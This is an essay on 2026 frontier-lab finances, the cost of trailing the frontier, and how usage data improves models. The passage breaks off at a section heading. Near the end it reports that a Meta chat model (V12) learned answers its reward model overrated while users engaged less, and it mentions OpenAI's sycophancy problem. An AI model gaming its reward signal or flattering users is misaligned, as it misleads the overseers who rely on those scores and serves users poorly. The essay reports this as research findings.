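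Anthropic's third-quarter accounts show the cost of buying compute late. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. It said the short-term compute cost "significantly more" than similar compute under multi-year contracts. SpaceX's full fee is $3.75 billion a quarter, so SpaceX probably accounted for most of the $5.0 billion. If Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, as Josh You estimates, short-term contracts made up about half of the quarter's compute bill.

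Anthropic did not publish how much extra it paid for short-term compute. If short-term compute cost 50 percent more than compute ordered in advance, the company overpaid by about $1.7 billion in the quarter, or by $2.5 billion if it cost twice as much. Saving either amount would have turned the operating loss into a profit, but quarterly revenue grew by $5.4 billion over the same period. Some of that growth would have happened without the extra chips, and some of the chips went to research. Still, Anthropic can afford a premium of this size because its customers pay almost $7 for each dollar it spends on serving them.

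The larger danger was that no supplier would have any compute to sell. Anthropic could not have known in 2025 that a competitor would have so much capacity available in May 2026.

### Whether Anthropic can pay for what it has now ordered

Before Anthropic filed its S-1 in October, its own announcements added up to a little over $180 billion of compute commitments, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Journalists' totals from the filing ranged from $542 billion to about $800 billion, partly because they treated chip leases differently. Anthropic's first amendment, on 2 November, gave a total of $895.4 billion, and its second raised this to $900.9 billion. Much of the apparent increase since September therefore comes from Anthropic disclosing contracts it had already signed.

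Tully counts seven large contracts worth $630 billion and reports that 70 percent of their value, or $441 billion, cannot be cancelled. The SpaceX deals probably make up most of the rest, if the later ones have the same 90-day exit as the first.

The payments run until 2045, and EconoTimes reports that they will total $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the first 12 months, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year through 2030. Annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $68 billion.

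Even if Anthropic's revenue never grew again, its reserves would cover the gap between revenue and spending for a surprisingly long time. By the end of 2030 it would have taken in about $288 billion, $163 billion less than its compute commitments. Salaries and other cash costs, at roughly $4.5 billion a quarter, would add about $75 billion, bringing the shortfall to almost $240 billion. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit to draw on (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

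In November, Anthropic also sold shares to the public for the first time. It announced the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth $93.5 billion, alongside a private sale (Anthropic, 2026). Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, puts the money raised at more than $100 billion. With that added to its funds, Anthropic could just about last until 2031 without any growth, as long as it ordered nothing more. If revenue fell by a quarter and stayed there, the money would run out around early 2030.

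Anthropic's revenue could fall quickly, because customers can leave or use less. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay according to how much they use. Most of the growth came from customers using more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic warned investors that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments, and that it expects growth to slow.

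Lower prices are another risk. Between the second and third quarters, contract discounts and price cuts on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan. The company's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and the donation charge, fell from 19 to 15 percent, largely because of the expensive short-term compute. Anthropic plans to replace that compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own data centres open.

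Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned that they could put their own need for chips first, and that they might learn enough about its business to help them compete. A lab that relies on buying compute at short notice to fill a gap is more exposed to this conflict of interest than one with firm contracts, although the contracts do not remove it.

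By November 2026, Anthropic had made compute commitments that would have been reckless a year earlier. Its revenue had grown twelvefold, and investors had supplied more than $200 billion since the start of the year. The sequence matters more than the final size of the commitments. Anthropic waited for its revenue to grow, used that growth to raise money, and then bought compute at a higher price than it would have paid by ordering early.

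### OpenAI's larger plans

OpenAI announced partnerships for more than 30 gigawatts in 2025. In February 2026, it gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute by 2030, which it presented as a more moderate plan. A presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Part of this 43 percent increase may come from a change in definition, since OpenAI described the February figure as compute alone.

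Over the same months, OpenAI's forecast of its cash burn between 2026 and 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Stan attributes the drop to partners, who finance much of the construction, so OpenAI's burn can fall while the total bill rises. A higher revenue forecast would also reduce burn, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed without the assumptions behind the May and July forecasts. OpenAI expected $350 billion of revenue in 2030, about ten times its 2026 revenue.

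When partners finance a lab's compute, their shareholders and lenders take on some of the risk. Shares of CoreWeave, which rents out computing infrastructure for AI, fell 12 percent on 4 December, when news of OpenAI's slower growth came out. Nvidia's shares fell 8 percent, but its chief executive had appeared before a Senate committee the day before, so the OpenAI news was not the only cause of the market's fall.

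Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) gives a third figure, $750 billion, for OpenAI's infrastructure commitments through 2030. These are deals OpenAI has made, whereas the $600 billion was a target and the $856 billion a projection of spending, so the differences between the three figures may overstate how much OpenAI changed its plans.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, much more than it forecast in February. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. 杨's *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026) reports that OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that its February forecast for 2026 was $25 billion. To reach $45 billion, OpenAI would have to burn an average of almost $14 billion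 in each of the other three quarters.

OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion for 2026, roughly $5 billion (about 16 percent) more than it had forecast, but it exceeded its burn forecast by $20 billion. 杨 attributes the outflow mainly to compute contracts and hardware development, including OpenAI's own AI chip and a consumer device. The overrun therefore reflects spending decisions rather than weak sales, although OpenAI would have spent the money on hardware development even with a smaller compute order.

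Demand became a concern only late in the year. OpenAI ended November with a run rate of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and around 20 percent below its internal expectations, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Even if the run rate stayed at $50 billion, quarterly revenue would rise from $10 billion in the third quarter to $12.5 billion in the fourth, because the run rate had already risen by the end of September.

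OpenAI forecasts $105 billion of revenue and another $40 billion of cash burn for 2027. If it starts the year with a run rate of $50 billion and grows steadily, the run rate has to reach about $190 billion by December to meet that revenue forecast. If the run rate stays flat, revenue will be $55 billion less than planned, and burn could approach $95 billion, less whatever OpenAI saves by serving fewer customers. A person familiar with its finances told Fortune that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it would still survive 2027, but it would need more money soon afterwards.

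OpenAI may need more money in any case. If the July projection of $278 billion still holds and OpenAI burns $45 billion of it in 2026, it will burn another $233 billion after that, about $100 billion more than it has. Raising that money has become harder. OpenAI has cut its current funding round to $20 billion, lowered its asking valuation to $1.25 trillion, and given investors more time to decide. Dina also reports that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

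### The two labs side by side

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, Q3 2026 | $17.0bn | about $10bn |
| Operating loss, Q3 2026 | $0.6bn | about $13.5bn |
| Latest run rate reported | $47bn (May) | about $50bn (end of November) |
| Cash flow | +$2.6bn in Q3 2026 | −$45bn expected for 2026 |
| Compute commitments to the end of 2030 | $451.6bn | about $750bn |
| Compute commitments after 2030 | about $449bn | not public |
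| Cash | $146.6bn in September, including credit, before the share sale | about $130bn in December |
| Latest fundraising | more than $100bn, in November | seeking $20bn |

The run rates are six months apart, so they don't show which lab was larger in November. Quarterly revenue is a safer comparison, and Anthropic's was about 70 percent higher than OpenAI's. Anthropic's net loss was far larger than its operating loss. It reached $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). But $94 billion of this was a noncash accounting adjustment for its financing agreements, which rose in value along with the company.

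Even after all its purchases, Anthropic is still more cautious than OpenAI relative to its revenue. Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments is larger than OpenAI's $750 billion only because it includes payments up to 2045. Through the end of 2030, Anthropic owes about seven times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and OpenAI owes about 19 times its own. OpenAI's total may include some bills it has already paid in 2026, but these are unlikely to close that gap.

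Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it listed. Reports of its value since then conflict. Dina says the Financial Times put it at $1.4 trillion, while Forlini says the shares are trading 45 percent above their offering price. By either account, Anthropic is worth more than the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI is struggling to raise money.

### How much of this comes from the size of the orders

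Anthropic kept its position despite ordering less compute, but it lost some customers and paid a premium for compute it bought late. OpenAI may have gained from this. Its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter, just as Anthropic's growth slowed, and some of those customers may have left Anthropic because it couldn't serve them reliably.

Mowshowitz has a different explanation. Users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model, its Fable model had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. In the autumn, early testers criticised OpenAI's GPT-6.2, and its poor reception was at least part of the reason for the company's flat run rate. Over these months, revenue seems to have followed the reception of each lab's latest models more closely than the size of its compute orders.

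Product quality depends partly on compute, though. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and train larger models, so a better product may come partly from earlier spending. The effect could take a year or more to appear. OpenAI's greater spending in the second half of 2026 may lead to better models in 2027, and the quality of Anthropic's models in early 2026 came partly from research compute that it refused to give to customers. OpenAI's pause in training in August also makes the two labs harder to compare.

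The two labs also sell to different customers. Businesses that use Claude to write software can use it more as soon as it proves worthwhile, and Anthropic's revenue rises with every request. OpenAI has a large consumer business and is still building up its advertising. If the labs had swapped customers, Anthropic's small order might have led to a smaller shortage, and OpenAI might have earned enough to pay for more of its large one.

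Anthropic was also lucky that a supplier with working data centres would sell to a competitor at short notice, and that investors would provide more than $200 billion within a year. Another lab could not count on either. If the supplier or the investors had refused, the shortage could have lasted until the orders from April began to arrive. OpenAI is now having trouble raising $20 billion, only weeks after Anthropic's share sale, which suggests that investors' attitude to a particular lab can change quickly.

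Demand was strong in 2026. Amodei had ordered less compute to protect Anthropic against weak demand, and the company didn't need that protection in a year when revenue grew twelvefold. The year's results therefore show the downside of ordering less, which was moderate, but not how much it would have saved if demand had been weak. OpenAI's results don't show this either, because its revenue also beat the forecast and its large cash burn came from spending more than it had planned.

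Since compute takes a year or two to arrive, much of what OpenAI arranged in late 2025 won't start running until 2027 or later. If its run rate stays near $50 billion, OpenAI will be the first real case of a frontier lab with too much compute and too few customers. If demand grows rapidly again, it will have capacity it ordered before the shortage. Anthropic has since placed large orders for the same years, so the two labs will differ less clearly by then than they did at the start of 2026.

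## What a lab loses by falling behind the frontier

A lab that buys less compute than its rivals will probably reach each level of capability later. It loses progress because its researchers have fewer chips and weaker models, and it loses revenue because customers can get a better model elsewhere. The two losses can differ greatly in size. A four-month delay is short for a research programme that takes years, but it may halve the lab's sales.

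### How much progress a smaller research budget costs

Amodei's logarithm and Tadepalli's exponent of 0.45 both imply diminishing returns: the last chip a lab gives to research adds much less than the first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, turns this into an arrival date. F measures how far a lab has come in his scenario, from 0 for an AI that automates coding to 1 for one that outperforms the top human experts, and it grows at the rate

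dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the lab's total compute and x is the share it gives to research. The exponent ε sets how strongly progress responds to research compute. Gan sets ε to one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. φ(F) is the productivity of research done with a model of capability F. This productivity rises with F because better models help build their successors.

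Every lab has to do the same amount of research to get from 0 to 1, quickly or slowly. Gan adds up what a full-speed lab does in T₀ months with a research share of x₀, sets it equal to what a lab with share x does in T months, and gets

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

The productivity term φ drops out because both labs pass through the same levels of capability. Here γ is ε times the growth rate of total compute. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so γ is ln 2/12, or about 0.058 a month. The full-speed lab has a share x₀ of 50 percent and takes T₀ = 18 months.

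If a lab halves the share of its compute used for research, from 50 to 25 percent, the right-hand side becomes 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59, and T is 22.1 months. Total compute grows eightfold in the first 18 months, so a quarter of it is by then four times what the full-speed lab used for research at the start. Near 50 percent, using one more percentage point of compute for research brings the arrival forward by only about three days.

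A lab that freezes its total compute still has to do the same research, but at its starting compute, which takes (e^(γT₀) − 1)/γ = 31.7 months even if half its chips stay on research.

The table gives the months to arrival for these and other cases. The 18 and 22.1 months in the first row come from Gan, and the rest follow from his equation. The last two columns assume that progress is proportional to research compute (ε = 1) and that the full-speed lab still takes 18 months.

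| Total compute | ε = ½, 50% share | ε = ½, 25% share | ε = 1, 50% share | ε = 1, 25% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 18 | 22.1 | 18 | 23.4 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 22.5 | 28.7 | 26.0 | 36.0 |
| Frozen | 31.7 | 44.8 | 60.6 | 121.2 |

How far halving the research share of compute delays a lab depends mostly on how fast its compute grows. If compute doubles every six months, which is close to Anthropic's actual fourfold growth a year, the delay is four to five months whichever exponent relating progress to compute is right. The exponent becomes important when compute grows slowly or not at all. If progress is proportional to compute, freezing compute stretches 18 months of progress to five years.

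The middle row is closest to a cut that a lab might really make. If a lab's compute doubles every year instead of every six months, the lab has 65 percent less of it after 18 months and, with Gan's exponent, arrives 4.5 months later. That is a large saving for a modest delay, but Gan calls his inputs illustrative, and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The equation also assumes that having less compute only slows research, although a lab with too few chips may be unable to do the largest training runs at all.

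### How quickly customers leave an ageing model

Patel told Amodei that a lab which stopped training new models would keep its margins for only two months. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) provides data on this by reconstructing weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every lab and can switch by changing one setting. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 model developers between February 2024 and October 2026. A trained model doesn't wear out, so if its share of sales falls while its price stays the same, something better has probably come along.

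One study tracked 62 frontier model versions, defined as those in the top tenth for capability at launch, starting four weeks after launch. The typical version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks, three quarters within 20, and 96 percent within a year. Newer models from rival labs took about four fifths of the lost share. The lab's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how the calculation treats customers' loyalty to a lab. Price cuts on older models explained almost none of the loss.

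These are shares of a fast-growing market. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so a version still on sale at the end of the year brought in only 8 percent less than at the start. Zhang and colleagues think the platform grew faster than the labs' total sales. If it had grown only as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic, the version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

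A lab that keeps releasing models can lose nearly all the revenue from an old version and still hold its place. For a lab that stops, the yearly rate at which it loses share is

θ × (1 − s) × a

where s is its current share, a is the yearly improvement of the frontier, and θ is the sensitivity of demand to capability. The unit of capability is one standard deviation among the models on sale. The frontier improves by 1.03 of these units a year, and θ is 2.74, which means that a model one unit better gets about 15 times the share. A lab with 27 percent of the market would lose share at a rate of 2.07 a year on a logarithmic scale, or 87 percent in a year.

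A lab that follows the frontier loses less, because it also improves. If it stays a fixed distance behind, its market share falls and then levels off. With the same estimates and unchanged prices, a lab that would have 27 percent of the market at the frontier would have about 15 percent if it trailed by three months, 8 percent at six months and 2 percent at a year. The 4.1-month delay from halving research would leave it with about 12 percent.

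A lab that falls behind could keep more customers by charging less. To make up for a lag of three and a half months, it would have to cut its price by between a third and 70 percent. The range is wide because Zhang and colleagues could not measure precisely how sensitive buyers are to price. The lab would earn much less at either end of that range.

These estimates probably exaggerate the loss for a lab with many large business customers. OpenRouter's buyers chose a service that makes switching easy, whereas a company that has tested a model and built it into its systems switches more slowly. The loss also depends on the type of work. In programming, which accounts for half of the classified traffic, a frontier version's share halves in nine weeks. In role-play it takes about seven months to halve, and in translation it doesn't fall during the first year. Anthropic, with its coding customers,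 would lose more by falling behind than a lab that sells translation.

### Jumping ahead or falling back

The final training run for a new release costs little compared with the revenue the release protects. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it costs between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent of the leading developers' combined annual revenue, based on training runs of $0.1–1 billion. Their estimate leaves out the experiments that lead up to the final run. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research compute in 2025 as on the final runs of the models they released that year.

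The same estimates suggest that matching rivals exactly is an unstable strategy. If a lab with 27 percent of the market is level with its rivals and moves ahead by 0.3 units of capability, about three and a half months of frontier progress, its share rises to 46 percent. If it falls behind by the same distance, its share drops to 14 percent. A lab with an equal chance of either outcome would average 30 percent, more than if it stayed level. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a firm whose rivals keep pace prefers to jump ahead or fall back. In their simulations of continuous investment, a firm that is 0.3 units behind invests almost nothing, while one that is 0.3 units ahead invests enough to keep up with the frontier.

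This result should worry a lab that cuts spending and expects to resume later. Once the lab is behind, an extra dollar of research brings in less revenue than it did before, so the lab has less reason to spend it.

They also simulated a simpler game in which two developers decide each month whether to pay for a new release or let the current model age. When a release costs 0.4 to 0.8 percent of annual market revenue, each firm releases four to six times a year, one or two months after its rival, and the lead changes hands eight to twelve times. When it costs 4 to 6 percent, each releases a little more than once a year, about five or six months after the other. For costs between 1 and 3 percent, they found no stable pattern of this kind.

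In this game, being behind for a few months is an ordinary part of competition. But research continues regardless, so either firm can release a model at the research frontier whenever it chooses to pay. A lab that has cut its research has no such model to release. The game is therefore a better argument for delaying or skipping a release than for doing less research.

A lab with a lead can slow down at less risk. When a release put developers ahead of the other leading labs, their lead shrank from 0.51 units to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. Those developers were still doing research, so a lab that had cut back would lose its lead sooner.

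### How far followers trail

Most of the evidence on labs behind the frontier comes from those that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of these labs are Chinese companies with less compute than the American leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day a publicly available closed model matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

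Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release, so launch-day figures make it look closer than it usually is. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate.

Other evidence suggests that followers are catching up faster. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. The time roughly halved from one era to the next, to 8.5 months for models that reason step by step and 4.8 months for agents. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can complete.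 That length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, and at those rates open models would catch up in about 11 months. But three eras are too few to establish a trend, and Epoch AI's averages point slightly the other way.

Open models lag further on harder or less familiar tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on those with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train for public tests, so the private ones probably give a better measure of the gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of 6–7 months on hacking and other cybersecurity tasks.

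Most followers are also well behind the best one. Artificial Analysis' November 2026 comparison of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, gives Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 46. The next model scores 35, and those from DeepSeek and Z.ai score 33 and 32. A lab that plans to trail the frontier by three months would need to be as good a follower as Moonshot.

All these comparisons start from the day a closed model goes on sale, but the leaders often have better models that they haven't released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of up to 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos. With a 114-day delay, a follower that is 93 days behind the public frontier could be about seven months behind the leader's own researchers. Customers can't buy the unreleased model, so the follower doesn't lose sales to it yet, but the leader can already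 use it for research.

### What it costs to catch up

Waiting reduces the share of its compute that a lab needs for research, even if the lab copies nothing. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates that a lab starting a year late can follow the full-speed path with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. It uses as many chips as the full-speed lab did a year earlier and reaches each milestone exactly 12 months later. This frees three eighths of its compute for customers.

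A follower that has to make its own discoveries should slow down rather than stop and restart. By Gan's equation, a lab that gives an eighth of its compute to research from the beginning arrives after 26.6 months, compared with 30 months for the lab that starts a year late. It also uses about a quarter less research compute in total, because spreading the work over time reduces the effect of diminishing returns.

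The argument for waiting is that somebody else will make the discoveries. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one lab makes an advance and releases a product, and others work out what it did and reproduce it. The followers avoid many of the failed experiments. They also benefit from general gains in efficiency. In late 2024 Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came close to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It had about a sixth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, the open model that had caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo that July. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of using a model of given quality falls by 71 percent a year, though the cost of training one may fall at a different rate.

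Distillation is a more direct shortcut. The follower sends a stronger model many requests, records its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This gives it worked examples of behaviour that the leader may have needed long experiments to achieve. But the follower can only distil a model it has access to, so it can't use distillation to overtake the leader or to learn from a model the leader hasn't released. The leading labs' terms also restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones. An American lab that chooses to follow would be unwise to depend on distillation.

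It is unclear how much each of these shortcuts saves, but together they seem to save a lot. Gan's equation implies that a lab working alone with a quarter of the leader's compute would finish 8.6 months behind, and one with a tenth would finish 15 months behind. The newsletter Interconnects AI describes Moonshot as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI on "far, far fewer resources", and Moonshot's latest model trails by about three months. The comparison is rough because Gan's scenario concerns more advanced AI, but copying and efficiency probably account for much of the difference between these lags.

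These savings also depend on someone else paying to go first. If several leading labs became followers at once, there would be less to copy, and everyone's progress would slow.

### Why a lag could become more expensive

A lab behind the frontier may match earlier models while customers are spending on newer ones. Interconnects AI argues that open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, but that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. In September 2026, Mozilla found that both open and closed models could handle tasks that take a person less than 8 hours. For tasks of 8 to 12 hours, a customer had to use a closed model or wait about four months for an open one.

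Benchmarks can miss differences between models that matter to users. Cloutier and his colleagues at SemiAnalysis still preferred Anthropic's Fable for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their own tests. They attribute this to Anthropic's better products as well as to the limits of benchmarks. Interconnects AI also found open models less robust, for instance on tasks with a lot of text. On OpenRouter, the ten best-selling model versions take 88 percent of revenue in a typical week, and programmers are the buyers most sensitive to capability. A leading lab also collects usage data from these customers.

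A larger danger is that AI speeds up AI research. In his scenario, Gan assumes that research is ten times as fast with the final model as with the first, for the same compute. The full-speed lab therefore takes 15 months to cover the first half of the distance and only three to cover the second.

A lag of a few months therefore matters more near the finish than early on. After nine months, the full-speed lab has covered 18 percent of the distance and a lab that gives 25 percent of its compute to research has covered 12 percent, so customers might hardly notice the difference. After 18 months, the full-speed lab has reached the finish, while the other has covered only 44 percent. The slower lab needs only about four more months to get there, but during those months its rival has a far more capable model.

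The gap might be smaller in practice. In the calculation, each lab does research with its own models, but a follower could also use the leader's models if the leader sells access. If the leader kept its best model for its own use, the follower could neither use that model nor distil it.

### When a lag of some months is cheap, and when it is fatal

A lab loses little by lagging three or four months if its fixed costs are modest and its customers mainly want work that existing models already do well. Low prices matter less to such a lab if it has also spent less to develop its models. In September 2026, according to Mozilla, one open model scored two points below Fable 5 at 30 percent of its price. Market growth also helps, since a lab whose share halves in a year when the market triples still increases its revenue by half.

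The same lag is much more dangerous for a lab that has signed contracts assuming it will stay at the frontier. Suppose Anthropic fell three and a half months behind and all its customers reacted as OpenRouter's do, so that its revenue fell from $68 billion a year to $34 billion and stayed there. With its existing commitments and the money from its share sale, it would run out of cash in the second half of 2029. OpenAI has less time, because if its revenue fell to half its present run rate, it could burn nearly $120 billion in 2027, almost all the cash it has. Both examples are harsher than the likely outcome, because many business customers would stay for a while.

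A lag is also more likely to be fatal if it keeps growing. A lab can keep its lag steady if its compute keeps growing and it can learn from what the leaders release. If it freezes its compute, loses access to their models, or stops investing because each dollar now earns less, it falls further behind every month. Cutting compute orders at the end of 2026 therefore affects how far behind a lab will be in 2028. If AI is accelerating research by then, a four-month lag may represent much more progress than it does now.

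## How people's use of a model improves the next one

A lab that loses customers also loses usage data. Turning usage data into a better model takes several steps. The lab can lose most of the data along the way and learn the wrong lesson from the rest.

### From one conversation to a new model

Meta has published an unusually complete account of these steps. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved a chat model through 15 versions. The model runs AI characters that users create and other people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The characters offer entertainment and company rather than help with work, but a coding tool or a general chatbot goes through much the same cycle.

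Suppose someone asks a character for advice about a quarrel with a friend. Meta logs the request, the answer and what the user does next. Automatic filters then screen out personal details and unsafe content. Far too many conversations remain to train on, so Meta discards those that closely resemble others and balances the rest. For example, at least 10 percent of the sample must come from the start of a conversation, and no more than 3 percent may come from any one character.

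Meta now has a request and an answer, but it doesn't know whether the answer was any good. Paid annotators read the conversation, pick the more engaging of two possible answers, and sometimes rewrite a poor one. Meta uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores until the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is close to

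1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with the same score are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of being preferred. The reward model can then score any number of answers that no annotator has read.

Next, a chat model writes several new answers to the same request. Meta keeps the one with the highest score, if that score is high enough, and trains the next version to imitate it. The new version then goes through reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores its answers. In this system the public mostly supplies the requests, and paid annotators supply most of the judgment about what makes a good answer.

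Before release, Meta tests the new version on standard benchmarks, compares its answers with the old version's, and counts faults such as needless refusals. It then randomly assigns some users to the new model and others to the current one, usually with about 10 percent of traffic in each group. After seven days it compares how much the two groups used the characters. Once the new version is in service, Meta uses its conversations as the data for the next version.

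Even a randomised trial can be hard to interpret. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) models a conversation in which each answer affects the user's next request, which affects the next answer. After a few turns, the trial's two groups may be asking for different things, so a difference between them can come from the requests as well as from the quality of the answers.

### What users reveal

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is easy to record, but few people give one. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) reports that an assistant that answers NVIDIA employees' questions about holidays, company policies and similar matters received 495 thumbs-down ratings in three months. At about 2,000 queries a week, that is roughly one complaint for every 50 queries. People were more likely to complain than to praise, and often didn't explain what was wrong. The team estimated that the two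 faults it later corrected by further training accounted for only about 8 percent of the complaints.

Implicit signals come from what people do anyway, such as keeping or deleting an edit, rephrasing a question, or giving up. A lab gets these signals from nearly every interaction, but it has to guess what they mean. Someone who closes the window after one answer may have found what they needed or lost patience.

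Corrections in conversation contain more information. A user who replies "I meant the Paris in Texas" shows that the answer was wrong and how to fix it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train on such replies without anyone having to label them. The model can use the reply as a hint to produce a better answer to the original request, and training then makes that answer more likely without the hint. Training this way on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, made models better at following instructions without harming their other abilities.

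When an agent finishes a whole task, the user can judge a complete result. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who develop models for the popular coding tool Cursor, expect this kind of feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents work for hours at a time. A bad result is hard to trace to its cause, though. If an agent took 200 steps before the user rejected its work, the lab still has to find the step that went wrong.

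A lab also learns things from its users that never become training data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. OpenAI decided to give this use more weight in its safety work. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that a model's communication style and how much effort it puts into a task matter to programmers but hardly show up in benchmarks. Such knowledge helps a lab decide what to build and test, and it can reveal missing training data. For example, Meta found that its model often answered Hindi speakers in English, and after targeted training the failure rate on a hard set of test cases fell from 75 percent to 1.5 percent.

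### What Meta gained from eight public versions

Meta developed seven versions with internal testers and a few small trials before it opened the product to the public in July 2024. It released eight more by the following spring. In the table, breadth measures how regularly people used the characters during the trial week, and depth measures how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all. The last column gives the share of cases in which a reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version's answer higher than the old one's.

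| Version | Change in breadth (%) | Change in depth (%) | Reward model preferred it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8, August 2024 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 | 52.2 |
| V9, September | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 | 53.6 |
| V10, September | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 | 63.7 |
| V11, October | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 | 66.5 |
| V12, November | +0.1 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 70.7 |
| V13, January 2025 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 | 58.8 |
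| V14, February | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 3.9 | 68.1 |
| V15, March | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 | 55.7 |

In Nie and colleagues' own figures, six of the eight versions had a positive effect on both measures, although they count seven as improvements. Only V10, V11, V13 and V14 had effects on both that were larger than the margin of error. If each gain lasted beyond its trial week, the gains together raised breadth by about a fifth and depth by about three quarters in seven months.

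Only part of this improvement came from learning from usage. In V9, Meta let characters draw pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7 percent, as much as the whole version's gain. In V10, characters began sending pictures unprompted, which was the main source of that version's gain. In a separate trial, a change in the reinforcement learning method raised breadth by 1.5 percent.

Meta tested the value of recent usage data by training two copies of the same model, one on requests from the latest version's users and the other on requests to earlier versions. The copy trained on recent requests achieved 10.6 percent more depth and 1.6 percent more breadth. Reward models also went out of date. One that Meta trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices correctly 72.5 percent of the time in that month's batch, but only 56 to 58 percent in the next three batches, where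 random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. A lab that stopped serving the public would keep its old conversations, but they would become less useful. How quickly they did so would probably depend on the product, since tastes in entertainment may change faster than programmers' needs.

Meta also made large gains before it had public users. Between V2 and V7, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 7.5 percent, largely because annotators marked and rewrote the faulty answers.

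A lab can train a model too hard on its own estimate of what people like, as Meta did with V12. The reward model preferred V12's answers more often than any other version's, yet people used the characters less. Reinforcement learning had produced answers that the reward model overrated. Another reward model, which Meta had trained on internal conversations, preferred V12's answers only 43.7 percent of the time. Nie and colleagues now recommend keeping these rates below 65 percent. But V14 reached 68.1 percent and raised breadth more than any other version, so disagreement between two reward models may be a better warning than a high rate from one.

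### Learning from the code that programmers keep

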